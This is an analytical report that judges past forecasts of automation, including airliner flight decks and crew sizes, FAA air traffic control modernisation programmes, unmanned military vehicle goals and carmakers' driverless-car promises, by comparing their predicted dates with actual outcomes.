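The planners' questions may explain why, since they mainly invited answers about new types of aircraft. According to NASA's *The Outlook for Aeronautics, Appendix B* (1976), the group visited 38 companies and industry representatives and 21 government offices, and received letters from 14 universities. It asked manufacturers when to expect new subsonic, supersonic, vertical take-off, cargo, hypersonic and nuclear-powered aircraft. Avionics appeared only as the last item in a list of technologies that might need work.

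Most industry leaders also told the group that no major new American airliner would enter service in the next ten years. Manufacturers usually make large changes to a flight deck only when they design a new aircraft, so a planner who believed the forecast had little reason to think about new flight decks. The forecast was too cautious. It failed after about seven years, when the 767 entered service in 1982, and the 757 followed at the start of 1983.

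The supersonic forecast failed in the other direction. Its horizon was nineteen years, so under the 30% rule the aircraft had to arrive between about 1989 and 2001. No such airliner has entered service by October 2026. If one ever does, the signed timing error will be at least +31 years. Concorde retired in 2003, so the forecast was also wrong about the direction of change.

NASA's planners did say their dates were "not intended as firm predictions". They were more confident about the broad directions aviation needed to take. For civil aircraft, these were more efficient subsonic flight, much better short-haul service (eventually by vertical take-off) and supersonic travel across oceans. Only the first has clearly happened. The planners also thought that, with enough research, the supersonic airliner and a quiet vertical take-off airliner could arrive five or more years before 1995. NASA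 would have done much of that research, so they had a reason to be hopeful.

Others at NASA were paying attention to the cockpit. The agency held a workshop on avionics and controls in June 1978, and Rediess and McIver (1979) edited its proceedings, *Avionics and Controls Research and Technology*. A 1979 survey for the agency, *State of the art survey of technologies applicable to NASA's aeronautics, avionics and controls program*, had more than 70 contributors and included a section on crew stations. The omission is therefore evidence about one planning exercise and doesn't show that nobody at NASA foresaw the electronic cockpit.

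### From five people to two

Airlines dropped the radio operator and the navigator first, as better radios and automatic navigation equipment took over their work. That left two pilots and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Some smaller jets had flown without an engineer since the mid-1960s, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. An agreement with the union averted a walkout in March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, and President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the question.

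McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely. They judged that two pilots could potentially also fly the 757, the 767 and the A310 safely, which were all still in development. They did not think safety justified a third crew member on any of the four aircraft.

The unions argued that automatic systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the crew's work. They wanted a third crew member to help look out for other aircraft and in case a pilot fell ill. They also complained that the FAA had tested the DC-9-80 without ordinary airline pilots and had not measured mental workload properly. Manufacturers and airlines replied that the systems were reliable, that a third person with little to do would become bored and distract the others, and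 that interruptions should be kept out of the cockpit.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Most supporters of three-person crews accepted that two-person crews were safe, and argued only that a third person added a margin of safety. ALPA conceded that the third person might one day be unnecessary. The task force noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to, which is a good reason to give less weight to the opinions of both sides.

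The argument relied heavily on the safety record, which was weaker evidence than it looked. In 1980 two-person jets made up about 24% of the American scheduled fleet and flew 42% of passenger departures. There were no fatal accidents that year in more than four million airline passenger operations, with either two-person or three-person crews, so the year can't show which was safer. The two groups also did different work. The figures imply that each two-person jet made, on average, about 2.3 times as many departures as each of the others, presumably because it flew shorter routes. McLucas and colleagues cautioned that the growth of two-person crews need not have caused the fall in accidents.

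The task force's forecast was still right. The 757, 767 and A310 went into service with two pilots, and the 747-400 later flew with a crew of two, where earlier 747s had needed three. By 1998 Federal Express was planning to rebuild several three-person DC-10s for crews of two. The task force had the advantage of looking only about a decade ahead, at aircraft whose designs it could inspect. It could also draw on about fifteen years of experience with two-person jets.

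### One pilot, or none

Going from two pilots to one has proved much harder. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied two versions. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on the flight deck from take-off to landing. Aircraft manufacturers proposed extended minimum-crew operations because, they said, cockpits already had enough automation for them. They also saw them as a possible step towards single-pilot operations.

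In September 2024 EASA's researchers tested the cruise proposal in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. They looked at workload, situational awareness and decision-making, both in normal flight and after failures. EASA concluded that, within the limits of the research, it could not sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement would be as safe as two pilots with current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (June 2025) reported that the agency reached the same conclusion about a single pilot for the whole flight.

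EASA wants more research and new technology before it takes the idea further. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats among the requirements. AVweb also reports that EASA said flight decks aren't smart enough to act as pilots. The official conclusion is more cautious, stating only that equal safety hasn't been demonstrated, which doesn't prove that one pilot would be dangerous.

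The difference from 1981 is partly in the evidence. McLucas and colleagues could point to routine two-person flying on thousands of jets, but no airline has a comparable record with one pilot in a large jet. EASA's researchers reviewed existing commercial flights with single pilots, but these used smaller aircraft, which are a limited guide to airliners. The jobs also differ. Most of the flight engineer's work was monitoring machinery, which machines do well. The second pilot checks the first one's decisions and takes over if the first becomes ill, and a machine that could do both would be close to being able to fly the aircraft alone.

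The law is another obstacle. *Single-pilot airline operations: Designing the aircraft may be the easy part* quotes a British law requiring at least two pilots on any public transport aircraft above 5,700 kg. Regulators alone can't waive that requirement, because it is legislation. The paper takes a 2018 American act, which called for a report from the head of the FAA, as a sign that such rules may change. The following year, ALPA argued that the risks of a single pilot outweighed the savings (Flight Safety Foundation, *ALPA Report Rejects Single-Pilot Crew Concept*, 2019). The union has an interest in pilots' jobs, but it also had one in 1981, when the task force thought its safety concerns were sincere.

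Arbuckle and colleagues wrote in 1998 that it would be "quite some time" before aircraft with no pilot carried airline passengers. Twenty-eight years later, none do. The forecast was vague, but they gave two specific reasons for it. The first was that nobody could model the whole airspace system, with its weather and many interacting parts, well enough to design an automatic controller at an acceptable risk and cost. The second was that removing the pilot doesn't remove human error, since people still design, build and maintain the aircraft.

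The second reason shows that pilotless airliners would sometimes crash, but not that they would crash more often than piloted ones. To settle that, someone would have to count the accidents pilots prevent as well as the ones they cause. People in aviation had long believed that pilots prevented far more accidents than they caused, but in 1998 only initial data supported them. The *BJT* columnist was more hopeful about automation in 2018, and thought that if current forecasters were right, aircraft would soon fly themselves. He gave no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong.

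### What automation did to the pilots' work

In 1981, supporters of two-person crews said that automation substantially reduced the crew's workload, while the unions said that it often increased the workload, and both turned out to be partly right.

Wiener and Curry had already set out the main worries in *Flight-deck automation* (1980), two years before the 767 carried its first passengers. They used accidents and incidents to show how people and automatic systems could fail together, and offered guidelines for designers. They accepted that automation had benefits but doubted that automating a task always made the whole system safer, and they suspected that flight decks might already be too automated.

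Fifteen years later *The Future Flight Deck*, a Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators and Royal Aeronautical Society paper by a group made up mostly of pilots, described what had happened. The automatic systems had left the crew with even less to do in the cruise, when there was already little to do. A change of route or runway could create a burst of work, because the pilots had to reprogram the computer when they were already busy. If something failed, the autopilot might stop working too, just when the crew most needed help. Automation had therefore reduced total work, at least in routine flight, while making some of the worst moments harder. The forecasters of 1981 had mostly argued about whether workload would go up or down, and an average workload figure would not show this difference.

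A review of the paper in the Society's journal cites work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 184 incidents that pilots reported confidentially to NASA. Three-quarters of the automation problems involved displays of the aircraft's vertical path, and few involved the map. A pilot can see at a glance whether an aircraft is left or right of its route, but its climb or descent may depend on which of several modes the autopilot is in, and some modes change without any action by the pilot. Reports like these show what confuses pilots but not how often it happens, because pilots choose what to report.

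Confusion of this kind could be fatal. At Nagoya in April 1994, a pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 accidentally switched it into the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot trimmed it nose-up. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 people died.

The journal's reviewer counted 15 serious "automation accidents" in seven years, 13 of them involving Airbus aircraft. This is limited evidence against Airbus, because the count was his own and he didn't compare it with the number of flights. After Nagoya, the FAA set up a study team with European regulators, NASA and university advisers. According to Arbuckle and colleagues, the team found weaknesses in how crews understood and managed automation across the fleet, regardless of manufacturer. The team's findings are better evidence than the reviewer's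 count, and the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 fitted the same pattern.

The problem persisted. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling. The crew stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. The pilots' paper had described this kind of failure in general terms fourteen years earlier. In 2013 a working group from the FAA and the industry, after examining accidents, incident reports and observations of ordinary flights, concluded that pilots sometimes relied too heavily on automation and could be reluctant to intervene. The group also credited automation with making flying safer, and found that crews regularly dealt with problems before they became dangerous.

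When members of the pilots' group returned to their paper in 2005, the Guild and the Society saw "little to change". They thought a decade of incidents had confirmed their principles. That is fair for the warnings, but much of the paper is advice, such as telling designers to keep the pilot at the centre of the operation, and advice can't turn out false as a forecast can. The group's members were also judging their own work. Their most specific expectation, a successor to Concorde with a crew of two, had not come true by then and still hasn't.

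The update contains one small forecast that can be checked. In 1995 the pilots complained that regulators wouldn't let them use the flight management computer to guide an approach, even where it meant less work than the older radio aids. The computers could already do this, but regulators weren't yet ready to trust the data in them. In 2005 the pilots expected satellite navigation to make such approaches acceptable. It has, and they are now routine at many airports.

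### Did flying get safer?

For a long time there was little sign in the accident figures that the new flight decks had helped. Arbuckle and colleagues reported in 1998 that the worldwide accident rate for commercial jets had been roughly constant for at least twenty years, during which both generations of glass cockpit arrived. Boeing had warned that if the rate stayed the same while traffic grew as expected, airlines would lose almost one aircraft a week by 2015.

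Flight crews were also still the most common primary cause of accidents. Boeing attributed 71.7% of the 1987–1996 accidents with a known cause to them, about the same share as in earlier decades. But a constant share is weak evidence that automation had failed to reduce pilots' mistakes, because the share would stay the same if accidents from every cause fell by half. Arbuckle and colleagues also point out that investigators who wrote "pilot error" had often not asked why the pilot made it.

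The flat accident rate is weak evidence too, because airlines replace their aircraft slowly. A jet lasts about thirty years, so many jets flying in the early 1990s still had classic flight decks. Any benefit from a new design would take decades to appear fully in fleet-wide accident figures.

The accident rate eventually fell. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, put it at 0.32 jets lost per million flights in 2015, excluding deliberate acts. At that rate, it would take more than 160 million flights to lose 52 aircraft, several times as many as the world's jets made that year. Boeing's warning described what would happen if the rate stayed the same, so the fall didn't prove it wrong. The rate fell partly because people had taken warnings like this one seriously.

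It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from automation. Over the same period, airlines improved their training, regulators required better warnings of high ground ahead, and engines became more reliable. Arbuckle and colleagues had predicted that training and procedures wouldn't be enough without better design, but the industry changed all three at once, so the record isn't enough to tell whether they were right. It does count against the suspicion that flight decks already had too much automation in 1980, because designers then added a great deal more and airline flying became far safer. Wiener and Curry were right about the kinds of accident that automation would cause, but there were too few such accidents to outweigh whatever brought the total down.

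### The flight deck predicted in 1998

Arbuckle and colleagues ended their paper with a list of features they expected on future flight decks. Here is how far airliners had adopted each one by 2026.

| Expected feature | What followed |
|---|---|
| Sidesticks linked to each other, ideally moving with the autopilot | Partly. Gulfstream put linked sidesticks in a business jet, the G500, in 2018. Airbus's airliners still have unlinked ones, and Boeing's have control columns. |
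| Control of the flight path without separate modes | No. Pilots still have to keep track of autopilot modes. |
| Large, sharp screens that can also show video | Yes, on aircraft such as the Airbus A350. |
| Graphical controls for suitable systems | Yes. Pilots of the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 can use a cursor. |
| Fast two-way data links | Partly. Text messages to controllers are common over oceans, but voice radio remains normal near airports. |
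| Voice control for suitable systems | No, not in ordinary airline service. |
| Modular electronics, with new hardware and software every 5–10 years | Partly. The A380 and 787 use shared computer modules, but regular replacement of the hardware has not become normal. |
| Displays in glasses (only "possible", in the longer term) | Rare on airliners, though military pilots have them in helmets. |

The list scores 3.5 out of 7 if the glasses are left out and each "partly" counts as half. The authors claimed only that future flight decks would have "at least some" of these features, which a single success would have satisfied. They also thought the next generation of flight decks could easily be a decade away. If the A380 counts as the start of that generation, the generation began in 2007, nine years after the forecast.

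The forecast for voice control was right about the technology but wrong about its use in airliners. It put cheap, robust speech recognition only years away, and by the early 2010s millions of people had it on their phones. Airline pilots still press buttons. A speech recognition error on a phone wastes a few seconds, but a misheard altitude could endanger an aircraft, and a manufacturer would have to satisfy a regulator that this wouldn't happen.

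The paper showed a better understanding of this problem than most forecasts. It explained that a manufacturer has an easier time with regulators if a new flight deck resembles an old one, and that airlines may refuse to buy an updated aircraft if their pilots need a new qualification to fly it. It also compared the useful life of computers, about three years, with the 45 years for which a cockpit design might stay in use (15 in production and another 30 in the air). It described the keypad of the flight management computer, which new Boeing 737s still have, as "hopelessly antiquated" in the eyes of younger pilots.

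These pressures influenced the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, largely so that pilots of those models could fly it with little extra training. The software relied on a single sensor. Two aircraft crashed after false readings from that sensor, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

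Even forecasters who understood these obstacles predicted more change than occurred. Features that would have changed how pilots fly, such as control without modes, arrived only partly or not at all, while those that arrived in full were mostly better versions of what pilots already had, such as bigger screens.

The table below applies the report's four questions to the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Completeness | Integration |
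|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1976: advanced supersonic airliner by 1995 | Wrong | None yet (at least +31 if it comes) | Nothing in service; the outlook also missed electronic displays and smaller crews | Partly: noise, pollution and cost, but little about the crew |
| Industry leaders, quoted by NASA, 1976: no major new American airliner for ten years | Wrong | Failed after about seven years | Missed the 757 and 767, and with them the glass cockpit | Partly: the cost to airlines of replacing old aircraft |
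| Wiener and Curry, 1980: automation brings new kinds of error and may already have gone too far | Right about the errors, probably wrong about the limit | No date | The errors occurred, but the overall accident rate later fell | Yes, the main subject |
| McLucas and colleagues, 1981: two pilots can safely fly the next generation of jets | Right | On time, from 1982 | Almost complete, and later extended to the 747 | Yes: workload, air traffic and certification |
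| The Guild and the Society, 1995: badly designed automation will overload pilots at critical moments | Right | No date | Later accidents fitted the warning; the expected successor to Concorde never came | Yes, the main subject |
| Arbuckle and colleagues, 1998: a new generation of flight decks in about a decade | Right | −1, if the A380 counts | About half of the listed features | Yes, but they still expected too much change |
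| Arbuckle and colleagues, 1998: no pilotless passenger airliners for quite some time | Right so far | No exact date | Complete so far | Yes: unpredictable conditions and errors by designers |
| Manufacturers, as reported by EASA: one pilot in the cruise, perhaps later for the whole flight | Not yet known | No date in the proposal | No approval for large airliners as of June 2025 | Partly: new procedures and training, but not enough proof of equal safety |

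## Official programmes with target dates: air traffic control and unmanned military vehicles

Governments sometimes set a target date for automation in a budget or a law, and auditors then check progress against it. Their reports, often written while the work is still going on, record the original date, the later dates and the reasons for each delay. The three American programmes below, two in air traffic control and one in the armed forces, all fell far short of their targets. In air traffic control, the government replaced old computers with new ones that did the same job, but it mostly failed to automate controllers' decisions.

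### The airspace plan of 1982

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. In the United States, controllers at about 20 en route centres direct aircraft flying between airports, and others handle arrivals and departures. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, each run by a small team. By 1982 computers could label the aircraft on a radar screen and warn of some conflicts, but controllers made the decisions and tracked each flight on a strip of paper.

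In January 1982 the FAA published a plan to rebuild the National Airspace System by 2000. FAA World's *National Airspace System Plan* (1982), a summary for the agency's staff, describes the plan's most ambitious part, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA). Computers would first find direct, fuel-saving routes, then plan the flow of traffic, then issue clearances well in advance, and finally take "full tactical control", the moment-to-moment job of keeping aircraft apart. One person could then run a sector. The FAA would also merge about 200 centres and radar facilities into about 60. It expected to spend about $9 billion in the first ten years and to save $25 billion over twenty years.

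Few people doubted that a computer could do the calculations. *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control*, a RAND study (Wesson et al., 1981), reported that laboratory simulations had already produced conflict-free routes and the instructions for flying them. The FAA was therefore forecasting deployment and its effect on costs.

Wesson and colleagues disagreed with the FAA about the role of controllers. They warned that controllers who only supervised the system wouldn't follow the traffic closely enough to catch and correct a computer's mistake in time, and they wanted controllers and computers to share the work. The FAA replied that, beyond a point, it was unsound to back up an automatic system with a less reliable human one. That reply is convincing only if the automatic system is more reliable, and nobody had built it yet.

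*Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology, describes this dispute. OTA thought the plan was technically feasible but its schedule possibly "overly ambitious", and noted that the FAA hadn't yet decided which jobs would go to people and which to machines. It also thought a shortage of airport capacity would limit traffic more than old computers would. Aircraft would gain little from cruising faster if they then had to wait to land.

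OTA also suspected that the FAA had rushed the schedule because it expected too much traffic. OTA was partly right. The FAA forecast that the number of civil aircraft outside the airlines would almost double to 408,500 by 2000, but there were only about 217,000 that year, hardly more than in 1980. Its forecast for airline passengers was much more accurate.

In *FAA's Plan To Improve The Air Traffic Control System* (1983), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, criticised the FAA for failing to set priorities among its projects, plan for delays or work out the costs beyond the first ten years. It is hard to judge a saving of $25 billion without knowing the full cost of achieving it.

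### The Advanced Automation System

AERA needed new computers and workstations, which the Advanced Automation System project was to supply. *Air Traffic Control* (Dillingham, 1998), testimony on behalf of GAO, gives the FAA's successive estimates.

| Year of estimate | Development cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1988, when IBM won the contract | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
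| 1994 | up to $7.6 billion | as late as 2003 |

In 1983, the FAA's five-part air traffic control project was due to be completed in 1996. By 1994, completion could be as late as 2003. The FAA restructured the project that year, after spending about $2.6 billion, and GAO judged that $1.5 billion of this was wasted.

| Part | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Equipment linking radars to the en route computers | It was working in every centre by 1993. |
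| Workstations for en route centres | The FAA switched to a simpler design in 1994 and finished installing it around 2000, close to the new schedule. |
| Workstations for controllers who guide aircraft near airports | The FAA cancelled them in 1994 and ordered a different system, STARS, for completion in 2005. |
| Workstations for airport towers | The FAA scaled them back in 1994 and cancelled them in 1997, because the benefits didn't justify the cost. |
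| New central computers for en route centres | The FAA cancelled them in 1994. Their eventual successor, ERAM, was fully in use in 2015. |

If ERAM counts as fulfilling the original plan for the central computers, the signed timing error is 2015 − 1996 = +19 years.

Eight months into the work on the en route workstations, the FAA and its contractor, IBM, already expected the software to be at least ten months late, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990). The FAA had also modified the contract 63 times, which added about $242 million to an estimate of $3.5 billion, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991). GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1993) blamed both sides for agreeing to a plan that was too ambitious, and the FAA for weak oversight of IBM.

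One requirement allowed the new system to malfunction for no more than three seconds a year, while the existing limit was two hours. The new limit was so strict because, as OTA had pointed out, controllers might be unable to go back to manual control if a highly automated system failed. The more work the FAA automated, the more reliable the system had to be. In 1994 the FAA relaxed the limit to five minutes a year.

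The FAA also underestimated how hard it would be to replace the paper strips. The strips display flight data, and controllers also write on them to record each change in a flight's route or altitude. The 1982 summary said that strips would "pass from the scene", but after twelve years the FAA decided that electronic strips were too difficult and costly, and kept the paper.

STARS then had the same problems on a smaller scale. By February 1998 its software was 50% larger than the estimate that the FAA and the contractor, Raytheon, had made fifteen months earlier. Raytheon had planned for each programmer to write 240 lines of code a month, lowered that to 180, and was getting 130. Writing 50% more code at 54% of the planned speed takes nearly 2.8 times the planned labour. Controllers who tried the equipment also listed 98 concerns, including a menu that covered the positions of aircraft. The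 delays also forced the FAA to spend about $655 million on interim projects, mostly to keep the old systems near airports running.

### What became of automatic control

By 1985 the FAA was promising the first AERA software for 1993 and the rest by 2000. Gary Nelson worked on the programme at Mitre, a non-profit research organisation that advised the agency. In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024), he recalls that by 2011 the only AERA function he knew to be in use was a version of the tool that checks flight plans for future conflicts. Controllers still keep aircraft apart in October 2026, so the signed timing error for full tactical control is at least +26 years. The direction was right, since controllers now have more help from computers, but the FAA completed very little of the change it had planned.

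The promised savings had looked doubtful since the mid-1980s, when Nelson's team concluded that the programme wouldn't reduce the FAA's costs. They found that the new equipment would cost more to run than the old, partly because each sector would have three large displays with their own processors. Merging facilities wouldn't necessarily save much on staff either, because controllers at busier facilities earned more. The team did expect airlines to benefit greatly from more direct flights.

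Nelson therefore thinks that stopping the programme was a mistake, and he blames Congress for looking at the FAA's budget and ignoring the benefits to everyone else. He has a point that those benefits should count, but they depended on AERA, the least proven part of the plan. GAO's reports also show that the project was in serious technical trouble years before 1994.

The least ambitious step in the FAA's plan worked. In 1982 the agency planned to move its existing software onto faster "Host" computers by about 1986. Some experts OTA consulted feared this would limit the choices for the later system and preferred a cheaper upgrade. OTA said only that the FAA hadn't made a persuasive case for its choice and should compare the options directly, while GAO thought the FAA was right to reject the upgrade. Nelson writes that the Host replacement was complete by 1989, about three years late. Controllers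 could keep working as before, which removed most of the integration problem.

### NextGen and its successor

In 2003 Congress started a second attempt, the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen). The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) describes it as a joint effort by the FAA and the airlines to modernise the system by 2025, at an estimated cost of $36 billion. It included satellite-based tracking of aircraft, digital messages between controllers and pilots, and better tools for planning traffic. The plan was more to help controllers than to replace them, so the planners had already given up much of the ambition of 1982.

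By the end of 2024, the FAA had achieved only about 16% of the total benefits it expected from NextGen (Shepardson 2025, *FAA 'NextGen' US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget*). The forecasts of benefits also shrank as their target dates moved back. The original promise was $213 billion by 2025, according to *After 20 Years And $40 Billion, Air Traffic Control Modernized Nothing* on View from the Wing, a critical travel blog. The FAA later estimated $161 billion by 2030, which the Inspector General called "overly optimistic" (Flying, *DOT's Inspector General Questions FAA's Assumptions on Next Gen*). By 2025 the FAA was projecting $36–63 billion by 2040 (AIN 2025).

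The FAA defends this as a good return on the $15 billion it has spent. However, most of the benefits go to airlines and passengers, and airlines have also had to pay for equipment. If the FAA and airlines together spend the estimated $36 billion, the lower figure for benefits would only equal the cost.

Software faults at the first centres delayed ERAM by about four years. Digital messages need matching equipment in the aircraft, and airlines have little reason to buy it before the FAA's ground stations are ready. Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* lists the digital messaging programme among several that ran years late and over budget, along with the Terminal Flight Data Manager, which gives tower controllers electronic flight strips. The FAA cancelled a new voice system for controllers. DOT OIG also blamed optimistic assumptions for the fall in expected benefits.

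One part of the air traffic control programme arrived on schedule. In 2010 the FAA ruled that aircraft in most busy airspace must broadcast their positions from 1 January 2020, and it kept to that deadline. It succeeded because it could keep unequipped aircraft out of that airspace.

The FAA claimed in its report on NextGen that all major systems would be in place by 2025, according to AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress* (2024). Many key programmes have since slipped to 2030 or later (*US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling*). Mullins's 30% rule allows a forecast made in 2003 for 2025 to miss by 6.6 years either way, so NextGen could still pass if the FAA finishes by 2031. That seems far too generous for a programme with a fixed end date.

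The government is now on its third plan. AIN (2026) reported in January that the Transportation Department's new air traffic control system would need about $31.5 billion through 2028, and that the FAA was closing its NextGen office. Congress had provided $12.5 billion in 2025. The existing system does need replacing, as a burnt copper wire cut off controllers' radar and radio for 90 seconds in April 2025. But the department allowed less than four years for the work, while the FAA originally allowed thirteen for the Advanced Automation System alone. The target date has not yet passed, but the earlier programmes are a strong reason to expect a delay.

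### A third of the aircraft and a third of the vehicles

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, the U.S. Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' aircraft for deep strike, meaning attacks far inside enemy territory, should be unmanned by 2010. It set the same goal for ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Senate committee that came up with the idea proposed an extra $246.3 million to speed up development of the technology.

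The armed forces met neither goal. In 2010 every American long-range bomber still had a crew. The Air Force and Navy had flown experimental unmanned strike jets, but the Pentagon ended their joint programme in 2006, and the Navy later decided that its first unmanned jet for aircraft carriers would be a tanker. The Army had included robotic vehicles in Future Combat Systems, a large modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, largely because of its cost and design. In 2015 the Army had no unmanned tanks or infantry fighting vehicles in ordinary service, and as of October 2026 the unmanned share of its ground combat vehicles is still far below a third. The signed timing errors are at least +16 years for the aircraft and +11 for the vehicles.

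Unmanned machines spread quickly in other roles. In a 2012 report, the Congressional Research Service counted about 7,500 unmanned aircraft in the American armed forces, or 41% of all their aircraft. Most were Ravens, small reconnaissance aircraft that a soldier launches by hand. The larger Predators and Reapers watched the ground for many hours at a time and sometimes fired missiles, mostly where the enemy had little chance of shooting them down. Several thousand ground robots went to Iraq and Afghanistan, where many inspected and disarmed bombs.

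If Congress had asked for a third of *all* military aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, the forecast would have passed under the 30% rule. Congress was right that unmanned aircraft would become common but wrong about which kind. Unmanned machines took on jobs that people do badly or at great risk, such as staying over one place all day or approaching a bomb. An unmanned bomber had to compete with crewed aircraft that the Air Force already owned and trusted.

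Whether the aircraft goal has been met also depends on what counts as an aircraft. Russia and Ukraine now attack targets hundreds of kilometres away with drones that destroy themselves on impact. If those count, a large share of deep strikes are now unmanned. But cruise missiles do much the same thing. If they also count, the United States had met the goal before Congress set it, because it already had far more cruise missiles than bombers in 2000.

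Congress wanted a third of the ground vehicle fleet to be unmanned by 2015, but almost none of it was. Unmanned ground vehicles scored much better in Kott and Perconti's study, where a tested system was enough for the full score.

### Whether a target is a forecast

A target date is when a planner wants something to happen, which may differ from when the planner forecasts it will. A planner may choose a date to win funds or make people work faster, even if meeting it seems unlikely. The FAA's head, Lynn Helms, wrote in 1982 that his plan still needed "a front-end funding commitment from the Congress", which gave him a reason to promise early dates and large savings. The military goals were instructions, and Congress could have thought them valuable even with a small chance of success.

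Nelson's memoir describes a forecast that differed from the official target. In 1987 his team estimated the cost of the Advanced Automation System, allowing for risk, and got a figure well above the FAA's. He remembers it as very close to the cost the FAA admitted seven years later. He no longer has the exact numbers, and people tend to remember their good predictions, so this is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, but better evidence that specialists advising the FAA didn't believe the official one.

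Some of the errors were probably honest mistakes, though. Raytheon had already won the STARS contract when it lowered its productivity goal to 180 lines of code a month, so it had much less reason to exaggerate, yet it still fell well short of the new goal. An audit that records working estimates like this one can show what engineers misjudged, even if the dates announced to Congress were partly meant to sell the programmes.

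Audits also show that relying on target dates cost the FAA money. The agency put off replacing old equipment because new equipment was supposed to be coming, then paid for repairs and upgrades when it didn't come. Airlines also had to treat the FAA's dates as forecasts when deciding when to equip their aircraft, whether or not the agency itself believed them.

But audits are a poor guide to how often official targets fail, because Congress tends to ask for them when a programme is large, expensive or already in trouble. Meeting a target also does not prove that the planner had foresight. The FAA's 2020 date for position broadcasts was exactly right, but the agency could ground operators who did not comply.

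## Driverless cars and medical imaging: recent forecasts that have come due

In the 2010s several carmakers promised cars that would drive themselves within about five years. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expected computers to outperform doctors at reading medical scans within five years, or ten at most. Most of these forecasts look too few years ahead to count as long-range, and the people who made them were already working with the technology, but nearly all the dates they chose were too early.

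### What the carmakers promised

People used "driverless car" for three different things. The first is a prototype that only has to make a trip by itself once, which Google managed in October 2015, when a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. The second is a taxi service with nobody at the wheel (level 4 automation), which has to make such trips all day for paying customers, although its operator can choose the streets and stop work in bad weather. The third is a private car that can drive itself on every road in all conditions (level 5).

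Ford made one of the clearest promises in August 2016, when it announced that a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car, capable of level 4 driving, would be in commercial use in 2021, as quoted in The Machinist. The car would carry passengers for a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service, and Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that it would have no steering wheel or pedals. Private buyers would get theirs later in the decade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. Ford gave no figure for "high-volume", as Fortune (2016) pointed out, so it could have claimed success with a fairly small fleet.

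The table compares Ford's promises with six other forecasts, two of them recent and one still far from due.

| Forecast | What it promised | Outcome by December 2026 | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars in a taxi service in 2021 | Never launched. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. | at least +5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars for private buyers later in the 2020s | Not yet due | none yet |
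| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars giving most of its rides within five years | People still drive most of them. | at least +5 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened a small service in San Francisco in 2022. GM shut it down in 2024. | +3, for a small service |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,500 registered in Texas, its main market | at least +6 |
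| Tesla, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | Missed. About 570 of its purpose-built taxis were on the Texas register by late October 2026, when they served only Austin. | probably +1 |
| Waymo, 2025 | Service in five more named cities in 2026 | All five had opened by September. | 0 |
| Morgan Stanley, quoted in 2026 | A million robotaxis in China by 2035 | Not yet due | none yet |

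*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews a larger set of 20 forecasts by executives, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks had collected by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. That is a terrible record, but the eighteen forecasts aren't independent evidence, because the companies were competing for the same investors and engineers. A company that admitted in 2016 to expecting driverless taxis in 2030 would have struggled to attract either.

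Brooks also doesn't count a car as driverless if it can call a person for help, so a more lenient scorer might pass some of the forecasts. In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, with nobody in the driver's seat. Ford would have been right if it had predicted only that somebody would run a small service of this kind by 2021, but it was wrong about its own business and about volume.

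Tesla's forecast of a million robotaxis was of a different kind. The company expected a software update to turn its customers' cars into taxis, so it didn't plan to build a million taxis in a year. But the cars would have to be able to drive themselves almost anywhere. Tesla has since built the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, and plans to keep most of them itself. It has also invited a few customers to buy one for $29,990, with the first deliveries due in December 2026, only in the Texas cities where its taxis already run.

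### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

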